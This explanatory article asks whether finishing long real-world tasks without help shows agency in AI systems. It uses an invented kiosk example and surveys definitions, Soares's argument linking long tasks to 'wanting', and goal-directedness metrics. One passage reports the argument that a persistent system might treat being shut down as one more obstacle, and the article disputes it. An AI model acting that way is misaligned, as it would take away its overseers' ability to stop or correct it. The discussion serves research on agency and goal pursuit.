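# Completing long tasks in the real world without help as a test of agency in AI systems

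## What agency, long tasks and real settings mean

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions in an environment towards some goal, and agency is the property of being an agent. People disagree about what else the two words require, but according to the *Further Details* page of the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI products compiled by university researchers, definitions tend to stress autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to accomplish complex tasks over a long horizon. A popular test based on that last ability counts a system as more of an agent the longer and more open-ended the tasks it can finish by itself in the real world. This test combines four measurements, which are easier to distinguish with an invented example.

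Suppose a company gives an AI system a thousand dollars, a kiosk that sells snacks and drinks, an email account and a single instruction to run the shop for a month and make a profit. A month later, the company announces that its system ran a business. How much weight that claim deserves depends partly on how long the task was, which is hard to judge from calendar time alone. It also depends on whether the shop was real, since the system may have emailed wholesalers who ship boxes and send invoices, or a program that the testers wrote to reply as a wholesaler would. Help matters too, because staff may have unlocked a frozen payment account or pointed out on day nine that the cola was selling below cost. Finally, it depends on whether the result was good. The shop may have shown a profit because the system set sensible prices, because it left the last invoice unpaid, or because a heatwave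 increased drink sales.

In a real setting, the system's actions affect people, services, money or objects outside the test. In a simulated setting, the evaluator produces or controls the responses to those actions. An intervention is any human action during the run that changes what the system does or removes an obstacle for it. Answering one of the four questions does not answer the others. For example, one system might run a simulated kiosk for a simulated year without help and go bankrupt. Another might make money in a real kiosk because an employee quietly corrected its orders every evening.

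### Human time, run time and steps

The length of the kiosk task can be measured in at least three ways. Human time is how long a skilled person would need. A practised shopkeeper might spend two hours choosing stock and setting prices, twenty minutes a day checking the shelves and answering messages, and an hour a week on orders. Over thirty days with four order sessions, that comes to 2 + 10 + 4 = 16 hours. Run time is how long the AI system works or waits on the task. Here it is thirty days, or 720 hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for deliveries to arrive and customers to decide. The number of steps counts separate actions, such as reading a message or placing an order. At forty a day, it would be 1,200.

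These figures are made up, but any task that consists mostly of waiting will show a similar gap. The kiosk task runs for a month, but its human time is only two working days. Run time can also be shorter than human time. Drawing up the accounts from a year of the kiosk's receipts might also take a bookkeeper 16 hours, while the same system might finish in twenty minutes. The two tasks have the same human time, but their run times differ by a factor of more than two thousand.

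Steps are the least stable of the three, because they depend on software that has little to do with the task. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the kiosk, the scaffold would start the model each morning, show it the new emails, pass its orders to the wholesaler and keep a file of notes. Repricing two hundred products takes one step if the scaffold includes a command that changes every price at once, and two hundred steps if it doesn't. The scaffold also affects what the system can do at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the same underlying model can rate very differently depending on the environment and the tools that developers add to it. Claims about agency therefore apply to a model, a scaffold and a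 setting together.

A long run time can test a system's memory and persistence even when it adds hardly any work. If the system promises a customer on day three that a certain drink will be in stock by day twenty, it has to remember the promise and act on it amid seventeen days of other business. An evaluation should therefore report both how long the task runs and how much time the work takes.

### From the thermostat to degrees of agency

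In the 1995 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig applied the word "agent" to anything one can regard as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. This is the standard textbook definition, and it doesn't mention how long a task takes or whether the agent succeeds. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the book, formalizes it as an agent function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible histories of what the agent has perceived and A is the set of its actions. The slides list thermostats as agents, along with humans and robots. A thermostat's agent function is very simple because it uses only the latest temperature reading. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) use the thermostat to show how much the meaning of "agent" has narrowed since large language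 models arrived.

The thermostat also shows a problem with measuring task length. It can keep a real house at the right temperature for ten winters without anyone's help. If length means run time, it outperforms every existing AI system, yet no one concludes that thermostats are highly agentic (agent-like). Measuring length by the time a person would need solves part of the problem, because a person could make each decision to switch the heating on in about a second. But over ten winters those seconds still add up to many hours, even though none of the decisions depends on another.

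*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) separates agency from autonomy. It uses the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. Many factory robots have that ability, but they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues say they are autonomous but lack agency. On this view, a system can work successfully on real objects for a long time without help and still not have agency.

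Later definitions added conditions to try to exclude such cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from computer science. Among them, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) define an autonomous agent as a system that acts on its environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues (2023) define an agentic system as one that takes actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. These conditions are matters of degree, and the field has never settled on a cut-off. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the complaint back at least to 1995, when Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

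Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids the need for a cut-off. Citing the variety of existing perspectives, Chan and colleagues list characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency instead of offering a yes-or-no definition. Kapoor and colleagues also declined to add a definition of their own, after finding that many researchers already thought of agency as a spectrum. Bent sets a minimum threshold and recognizes degrees of agency above it. To meet the threshold, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of its surroundings between interactions. A thermostat with one fixed target would fail, but Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as a modest agent because it stores a map, works around obstacles and returns to its charger.

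None of these accounts requires an agent to have an inner life. Chan and colleagues explicitly set aside consciousness and moral agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require human-like mental states. Many philosophers would want more before calling something an agent. For example, on what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the intentional view, an agent acts from beliefs and desires.

### The place of long tasks in the graded accounts

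The graded accounts of agency are similar, but they give long tasks quite different roles, and not all of them endorse completing such tasks without help as a test of agency.

Chan and colleagues name four characteristics. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective (measuring this is a separate problem). Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time to achieve a goal, or to make predictions over a long horizon. They give the example of a literature review, where a person using a search engine types the queries, reads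 the papers and writes up the findings, while a more agentic system would need only the topic.

The definition of long-term planning includes decisions that depend on one another, which the thermostat lacked. It is also loose enough to count predictions over a long horizon, so a program that forecasts sales for the next decade and never acts would score on this characteristic. The definition concerns how people designed or trained the system, not whether it finishes anything. Finishing a task is instead part of the definition of underspecification, which uses the word "accomplish".

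Length has a smaller role in the account by Kapoor and colleagues, who sort the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic into three clusters. The first cluster is environment and goals. Systems are more agentic if they operate in more complex environments, or pursue complex goals without instructions on how to do so. A long time horizon is one example of what makes an environment complex, along with the range of tasks, the presence of several stakeholders and unexpected changes. The second cluster is the user interface and supervision, where instructions in ordinary language and less oversight both count towards agency. The third is system design, which covers the use of tools, the use of planning, and whether the language model controls what happens next. A system can meet the design criteria even if it performs badly. For example, a kiosk program with a planner, six tools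 and a language model deciding its next steps would be agentic by design even if it ordered far too much stock on the first day and never recovered.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest to this test. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, graded from none to full. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it is, so it covers the difference between a real and a simulated kiosk. Generality is the range of tasks and domains. Long tasks fall under goal complexity, which has six levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the kiosk.

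| Level | What the system can do | In the kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, no goal | Pursues no goal, and so is not an agent | A price list on the wall |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Reorders cola when ten cans are left |
| GC.2, low | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Finds the cheapest cola by writing to several wholesalers and comparing offers |
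| GC.3, intermediate | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Splits "make a profit" into stock, prices and orders, and deals with each |
| GC.4, high | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Keeps cash back for Friday's invoice while stocking up for a hot weekend |
| GC.5, unbounded | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague objectives | Opens the kiosk after the instruction "do something useful with this money" |

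The table does not include time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some definitions stress planning over long horizons, while others accept any objective, however quickly a system can reach it. They argue that complexity is what matters. They suggest approximating the complexity of a system's goals by the length of the plans it can reliably carry out, relative to the effort people typically need for comparable tasks. They cite work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues on time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a system completes with a stated probability.

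Task length can be a misleading proxy, as their own ratings show. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at GC.2, although a game can run to a couple of hundred moves, each of which constrains the later ones. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, which answers a request in a single reply, one level higher. A Waymo self-driving taxi reaches GC.4 on trips that a human driver would finish in minutes, because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while the traffic changes around it. Ranking the three by length of task would give a different order. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, so they do not refute the proxy, but they do show that its proposers also consider factors other than duration, such as trade-offs between objectives and constraints of the form "achieve this without letting that happen". For example, a kiosk that must make a profit over a month without selling energy drinks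 to children has a harder goal than one that must only make a profit over the same month.

Bent grades temporal coherence as a separate dimension, alongside environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and goal-directed behaviour. Temporal coherence is the ability to operate consistently over time, using memory and an up-to-date picture of the situation. The levels range from a smart home that remembers recent temperature settings to an imagined research system that connects a failed approach from months ago with a method that has just worked. The promise on day three depends on this ability. Temporal coherence is distinct from the complexity of the goal, and a task that takes the system a long time to run tests it more directly than one that would take a human a long time.

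### Turning the levels into numbers

Levels of this kind are hard to apply without relying on someone's opinion of which level a system has reached. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a survey with a public website called the Agent Compendium, collects the metrics that researchers have proposed for each of Bent's five dimensions. Two of its headings under goal-directed behaviour, goal complexity and goal execution, relate to long tasks.

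For goal complexity, they list hierarchical planning (splitting a task into subtasks at different levels of abstraction), the number of objectives a system must optimise at once, and plan length. They define plan length as the estimated number of steps an AI system needs for a task, compared with the number a person would take on a similar task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use a baseline of human effort, which can be measured in hours. The difference is small, but it matters because changing the scaffold can multiply the number of steps by two hundred.

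For goal execution, Lassiter and Bent take two simpler formulas from work by Waseem AlShikh and colleagues. The goal completion rate is the percentage of tasks completed successfully, and the decision turnaround time is the time from start to completion. Neither fits the kiosk well. With a single month-long attempt, the completion rate can only be 0 or 100, and the result depends entirely on who defines success. With many tasks, the rate gives a month of shopkeeping the same weight as reordering one crate, so a developer could raise it by adding more reordering tasks. The turnaround time is thirty days for any kiosk that stays open, however well it is run. Lassiter and Bent also present turnaround time as a measure of how quickly an agent delivers value, so shorter is better, whereas longer tasks count for more on the yardstick. To serve the yardstick, an evaluator would have to report the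 completion rate separately for tasks of different lengths in human time, which is roughly the idea behind time horizons.

Other metrics in the survey suggest what researchers count as long. Chiappetta and Mahari's scale of temporal commitment classes persistence over two or three steps as short-horizon and gives no number for the long-term plans at its upper levels. Meshkov's memory test counts eight or more steps as long-range. The kiosk system, at forty steps a day, would pass that mark early on its first day. Lassiter and Bent also include the rate of human intervention as a safety metric. They include much less on whether the setting is real. Their metrics for environmental interaction cover architecture, navigation, tool use, spatial analysis, consistency and robustness, and a system could do well on all of these without leaving a simulation.

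### Deciding which products are agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria for agency to decide which products to list. It includes 30 of the 95 candidates considered, all judged as of 31 December 2025. A product must meet all four agency criteria: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. These criteria draw on Chan and colleagues, on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and on a scheme of autonomy levels by Kevin Feng and colleagues; the index offers no new definition of agency. A product must also be publicly available and usable off the shelf for general purposes, and it must pass at least one test of impact, such as having a developer worth a billion dollars or more.

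As worded, the goal-complexity criterion describes something close to running the kiosk. A listed agent must be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", through long-term planning, subgoals and decisions that depend on one another over time. In practice, Staufer and colleagues require that the product can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and can work from a high-level description of the task without step-by-step instructions. (A tool call is one use by the model of an outside function, such as a web search.) Three tool calls would let the kiosk system look up how much cola is left, check the wholesaler's price and place an order, which is about a minute's work in running a shop. The requirement for the setting is similarly low. In practice, environmental interaction means write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools.

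The Index's low bar suits its purpose, which is to document what developers disclose about products already on the market. Three tool calls with write access are enough to separate these products from chatbots that only reply with text. But an entry in the Index is not evidence that a product can finish a long task. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did no experimental testing, though they opened accounts and explored demos where they could. Their use of the word "reliably" is therefore based on documents, many of which the developers wrote.

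The previous edition of the AI Agent Index, from 2024, drew on the same literature. According to its *Further Details* page, its selection criteria came from Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* reports that 67 systems met these criteria, and that long-term planning meant being able to reason through a problem of several steps, make a plan and carry it out in sequence. Such a plan may take ten seconds or a week. Both editions treat long tasks as part of the idea of an agent, but task length has almost no effect on which systems they include.

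Taken together, these accounts give a criterion that none of them gives in full, which is that a system is more of an agent if it can complete longer tasks, measured in human time, with a good result in a real setting and with little or no human help. Task length comes mainly from the discussions of planning and goal complexity, real settings from directness of impact and efficacy, and the limit on help from autonomy and supervision. The requirement of success comes from words such as "accomplish" and "reliably", which the definitions seldom explain.

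## Whether finishing long tasks shows that a system pursues goals

A system that finishes long tasks without help may not be pursuing a goal. Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about an outcome, which is different from how capable the system is. If the kiosk system ends its month in profit, someone who sees only the final accounts can't tell whether it kept working towards a profit or followed sensible routines in a month when nothing went wrong.

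The best-known argument that finishing long tasks reveals goals is in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Language models at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything. Soares claims that these are more or less the same fact.

### The argument from obstacles

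Soares begins by explaining that long tasks are hard because they require getting a complicated world into a particular state that it wouldn't reach by itself, while unforeseen events keep happening. During the kiosk's month, the main wholesaler might close, the card reader might break, or roadworks might cut off the street.

The system can't prepare for all of this in advance. In an earlier comment quoted in the discussion of the post, Soares imagines writing out everything a biologist will do over a research project. The author of the plan would have to include a branch for every possible result of every experiment and work out what the result meant in each branch. Nobody could write such a plan. It takes far less work to keep a reasoner running, because it only has to interpret the results that actually come in.

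A system that finishes the task has to deal with obstacles and turn back towards the same outcome after each one. If the kiosk system started studying electronics because the card reader broke, and never went back to running the shop, it would make no profit. Soares calls this turning back "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which refers only to observable behaviour. He wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, he would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. In this sense, a system wants an outcome more if it brings the outcome about from more starting points and despite more kinds of obstacle.

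Soares says the connection between finishing long tasks and pursuing goals seems almost tautological to him, and given his definition, it nearly is. The premise that long tasks can't be finished without this kind of steering is still open to dispute, and whether it holds depends on the task. One of his own examples is writing a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. A critic in the discussion points out that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant the hints. Few surprises interrupt that work, even though it is long, so the argument is much weaker for writing a book than for running a shop.

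He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may steer towards a target other than the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led to descendants in the ancestral environment, but the invention of birth control showed that humans had never been aiming at descendants as such.

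This limits what a finished task can show. The kiosk system could produce the same good month whether it was steering towards profit, a high bank balance on the day of the report, or friendly messages from the owner. Soares also infers that a system skilled at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Persistence alone does not support that inference. According to a later review of the post, a system could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and the second could override the first where they conflict.

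### Where the goal is

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a language model "wants" X in Soares's sense if it responds to a request for ways to achieve X with good strategies that adapt to obstacles, yet its user can make it want Y by typing a different prompt. He argued that the case for AI systems being dangerous requires a kind of wanting that people can't redirect so easily. Christiano accuses Soares of switching between the two senses, using the weaker one to show that capable systems have wants and the stronger one to show that they would resist control.

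A defender of the post answered that a want is still a want if people can see and change it. The defender separated whether a system has goals from whether anyone can control them, and read Soares's post as mainly about the first. Christiano replied that it would then be simpler to say that language-model agents already achieve goals, and the defender largely agreed. This leaves little of the original disagreement about long tasks, because if an ordinary prompted model already counts as wanting things, finishing a longer task shows more of a trait it already had.

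Christiano also doubts that task length is the right variable. He expects systems that earn high reward across many situations to be especially likely to want reward, or something reliably correlated with it. That tendency would grow with general competence, whether the tasks are short or long.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also took part, asked where in the system the long-term goal would have to be. He imagined training an AI to pursue an objective over six months by having a person review each hour of its work and rate how useful the actions looked. The system may learn to want the reviewer's approval of the last hour, if it learns to want anything. He compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps assigning the next task. The company reaches its six-month target although the employee never thinks beyond the current week. Greenblatt thought the language-model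 agents of 2023 worked like this, with human engineers supplying the long-term direction through the scaffold.

He conceded that training on hourly ratings might produce much worse results than training on the final outcome. He also conceded that his assessment would change if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) instead of from imitating people and human engineering. His reply therefore has to be checked again for every new generation of systems.

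Another reply on the forum LessWrong accepts Greenblatt's description of the parts but draws a different conclusion about the whole. The language model alone may not want anything in the outside world, but the model and the scaffold that keeps calling it may together form a system that steers persistently towards an outcome. This is another reason to ascribe agency to the two together, since the steering may not exist in either one alone.

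Chess programs raise another problem for Soares's definition of wanting. Soares grants that a chess program shows some wanting, because it drives the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. A critic on LessWrong replies that the program will do nothing if someone flips the board over, because it doesn't represent the game as taking place in a room. If such a program counts as wanting to win, then wanting tells us little about how a system will act in the world. If it doesn't, then a system can plan far ahead without wanting. Soares's definition can handle this case if it specifies the range of obstacles, since the program steers past every obstacle that is a legal move and past no others. But then "wants to win" and "wants to make a profit" are incomplete descriptions unless they specify what might get in the way.

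Other critics distinguish the ability to pursue goals from having goals of one's own. A person can pursue almost anything for an afternoon without devoting their life to it, and an assistant that carries out a month-long request need not have a plan of its own for the month after. One critic tried to turn this into a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that beat a random bookstore novel half the time in blind comparisons, and an 85% chance that, if so, systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The point in dispute was whether the systems would be tool-like, and the participants could not agree on how to judge that, although they could say how to judge the novels.

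### Scale as one part of having goals

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at several laboratories, distinguishes a system's design objective from its own goals, a distinction that Soares's behavioural definition ignores. The design objective is what the system's makers, or evolution, selected it to do well at, while its own goals are what it is trying to achieve. Insects help to maintain elaborate societies without having that as a goal. Similarly, a program might trade shares profitably without understanding what a profit is.

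Ngo looks for six traits in judging whether a system has goals of its own, and each is a matter of degree. Self-awareness is the system's understanding that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world. Planning is considering many possible courses of action, including long ones. Consequentialism is choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time. Coherence is being internally unified in carrying out the plan the system judges best, and flexibility is changing the plan when circumstances change.

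A month of successful shopkeeping is good evidence of flexibility, provided that something went wrong during the month. It is weaker evidence of scale, which is what "long-horizon" seems to refer to. Ngo uses "sensitivity" to mean only that differences in distant outcomes sometimes change what the system does now. A kiosk system that reorders whenever a shelf is half empty and answers each email as it arrives could trade for a year without basing any choice on anything beyond the next delivery. To detect scale, a tester would have to change something distant while keeping present conditions the same. For instance, the owner could tell the system on day five that the lease will end on day thirty, and watch whether it stops buying stock that takes three months to sell.

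Ngo doesn't expect the six traits to appear automatically as systems become more intelligent. He can imagine a model that answers questions no human can and still has none of them, because nothing in its training selected for them. But he also argues that agents trained in open-ended environments do better if they think about the long-term effects of their actions, and that developers have commercial reasons to build such agents. If so, the ability to finish long tasks and goal-directedness may occur together in practice because the same training produces both.

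### When behaviour is enough, and when it isn't

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view is the most favourable to the criterion. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance relies on what the parts are for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and expects it to act sensibly on them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's claim as being that ascribing mental states such as goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. This view sets no further condition on how the system works inside.

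On Dennett's view, a kiosk system that keeps the shop profitable through a month of mishaps has a goal if assuming that it is trying to make a profit is a good way to predict what it does. Someone who assumes this would expect the system to look for another supplier or raise its own price when the price of cola rises. Nobody could predict that from the physics of the computer, and few could predict it from the code. Dennett applies this intentional stance even to thermostats, but there it adds almost nothing, since anyone who knows how the switch works can predict the heating just as well.

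That comparison with rival explanations is essential because any behaviour can be described as maximising something, for example a score of one for doing exactly what the system did and zero for anything else. Such a description fits perfectly but predicts nothing. Ngo also worries that the intentional stance works well only if the observer already has a good idea of which goals are likely. People have that for other people and most animals, but they may not have it for a neural network with a trillion parameters.

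In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) look for more than predictable behaviour. They describe agency through seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Goal-directedness here means being able to have or acquire goals and to direct internal resources, such as energy or thought, towards them. They write that today's AI agents mostly get their goals from the people operating them and are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans, whereas natural agents, including humans, also form and revise their final goals.

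The kiosk system can decide to stop selling crisps, but it can't decide that profit isn't worth pursuing. More months of successful trading would not remove this limit on what it can reconsider. However, Chai and Railton don't require an agent to be able to revise its ends. They count a sponge larva as an agent with a low profile because it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, and they say much the same of a robot vacuum cleaner.

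Unlike the kiosk system, the larva is itself worse off if it fails, because it needs somewhere to settle. Chai and Railton note that the earliest agents must have been able to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, or agency could not have evolved. If the kiosk goes bankrupt, the company bears the loss, and the same model can open another kiosk the next morning. Anyone who thinks an agent must maintain itself through its actions will therefore exclude the kiosk system, however long it trades.

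These demands conflict with Soares's argument that returning to the same target after every obstacle is the mark of wanting. If revising one's ends is a mark of fuller agency, then dropping the target can be one too. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion compares many human goals to an apple-pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without any struggle to keep itself going. A kiosk system that closed the shop in week two because the street had emptied would have failed the task, but whether it had shown less agency than one that stayed open depends on which account is right.

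### Finishing without a goal, and having a goal without finishing

Suppose a scheduled program has copied the kiosk's accounts to a backup disk every night for ten years. No one has touched it, the disk is real and every copy is correct. Then the disk fills up. The program issues its usual command, which fails, and it does the same every night after that. The ten years of successful copies were no evidence that the program was steering toward a goal, because no obstacle had tested for it until the disk filled up.

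A memorised recipe is harder to detect. If the kiosk's month is simulated and the model met the same month many times in training, it can replay the orders that worked before and make an excellent profit on a task with a human time of 16 hours. But if the testers close the wholesaler on day ten, the model keeps sending it orders. A longer task helps evaluators detect this only if the extra length brings something new. Real settings help because no real month repeats exactly, though a quiet month may closely resemble an earlier one.

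In a third arrangement, an engineer has written the whole plan into the scaffold: check the shelves each morning, get three quotes, take the cheapest, and write to the bank if a payment fails. The model only drafts the emails and reads the replies. This system recovers from setbacks, at least those the engineer thought of, so the system as a whole steers towards a profit to some extent, though the model inside it may not. A tester could find out by removing the plan and seeing whether the system still turns back towards a profit after a setback.

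A system can also pursue goals without finishing long tasks. The sponge larva could never finish a task that would take a person a day. A chess program with one minute on its clock steers towards checkmate whatever legal move its opponent makes. An animal that chases prey for thirty seconds, changing direction whenever the prey does, is pursuing a goal on almost any account that doesn't require reflection. Ranking these systems by the length of the tasks they finish would put the larva and the chess program below the backup program. To compare how strongly systems pursue goals, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on task length.

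### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a utility function U than by guessing at random. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is.

The hypothesis has to allow for systems that pursue U badly. So for every level of success at U that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches that level on average. This adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal itself. They then choose, from all these model behaviours, the one that best predicts what the system really does:

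MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ]

π is the system's actual behaviour and π′ ranges over the model behaviours. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, the formula adds up their terms.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model behaviour that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between the two options scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness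 (MEG) is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options, and a mouse that ignores the cheese has a MEG of zero.

Three properties of MEG bear on long tasks. A system can't score above zero for an outcome it has no way of affecting, so the sales forecaster that never acts can't score above zero for sales. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese predicts the behaviour of both equally well (MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign could fix this). And the maximum score rises with the number of decisions. If the 80% mouse faces thirty separate corridors, its total is 30 × 0.19, or about 5.8, far above the perfect mouse's 0.69 in a single corridor. Its score rises because there is more evidence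 that its behaviour is no accident, not because it pursues cheese more reliably. For the same reason, a thermostat that makes the right choice thousands of times each winter would accumulate a very high score.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer looking for evidence of a distant goal therefore doesn't have to wait for the distant outcome. However, appearing goal-directed towards tomorrow's state doesn't imply a goal for next week, since a system may care about tomorrow and nothing later.

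However, MEG doesn't separate goals from skill. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* reports scores for a policy in a small grid world that makes a growing share of its moves at random. Its score for the known goal was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and 0.001 with 80%. A clumsy system that tries as hard as it can would therefore score much like one that hardly tries.

### Measuring how much of its ability a system uses

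Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address that problem directly. Tom Everitt was also an author of the MEG paper. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they measure it by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

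GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the score on the task. E[R_π] is the model's average score, E[R_π₀] is the average score from acting at random, and max E[R_πc*] is the best average score that a system with the same relevant capabilities, c, could reach. A model that does no better than chance gets 0, and a model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random choices give 15 cm on average. One model is bad at measuring blocks, so that 15.8 cm is the best it could manage, and it builds 15.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Another measures well enough to reach 17 cm but stops at 16 cm, which gives 1 / 2 = 0.5. The second model builds the taller tower and gets the lower score. (These heights are invented, but the tower is one of the real tasks.)

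No one can observe the best score that a model's abilities would allow, so Everitt and colleagues infer it from subtasks. In their simulated world of blocks, each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, and a model can measure as often as it likes. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record how far off its estimate is. Then they simulate the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they add errors drawn from the model's record to the true heights, pick the two blocks that then look tallest, and note the true height of the resulting tower. The average of these heights is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task.

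The tower task tests information gathering. In a cognitive effort task, the models know the heights of the blocks and have to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible, with subtasks for listing the possible arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best. In a plan-and-execute task, they also have to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction 20% of the time. A combined task hides the heights again. All of these tasks use three to five blocks, so they are very short compared with the kiosk task.

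Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed even on these modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then used the inaccurate ones it had.

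The results distinguish goal-directedness from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well during the full task as they did when building was tested separately. The GPT-4 models were excellent at building when tested on it alone but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

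Another possible explanation is that models get worse as the text they process grows longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this on the Gemini models by leading them through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the full task, so length of text wasn't the whole explanation. Other assumptions are harder to check. The score assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like poor motivation. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give brief answers may measure each block only once because it is effectively pursuing brevity instead.

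The most useful finding for this criterion is that systems fall short of their abilities when a familiar piece of work becomes part of a larger task. A long task contains many such pieces, so a system may fail it because it doesn't fully apply its abilities, as well as because it lacks them or because small errors compound over many steps. It is less safe to infer from success that a system fully applied its abilities, since a very capable system could finish a long task while using only part of what it can do.

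### Results from later models

Everitt and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and ran them without scaffolds. They also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but found them hard to evaluate because the models often invented the environment's responses. Later studies examine newer systems with different methods, so their results can't be used to extend the 2025 scores.

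*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have completed a requested quantity of work. In part of the benchmark, an agent has to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from a code repository, and an external program checks each one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 solved many of the 50-item tasks, but with 100 items they succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition. Each extra item is no harder than the ones before, so the agents seem to have failed to persist. However, they may instead have lost track of what they had already submitted. Testing separately how well the agents keep track of their submissions, as Everitt and colleagues did with block heights, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

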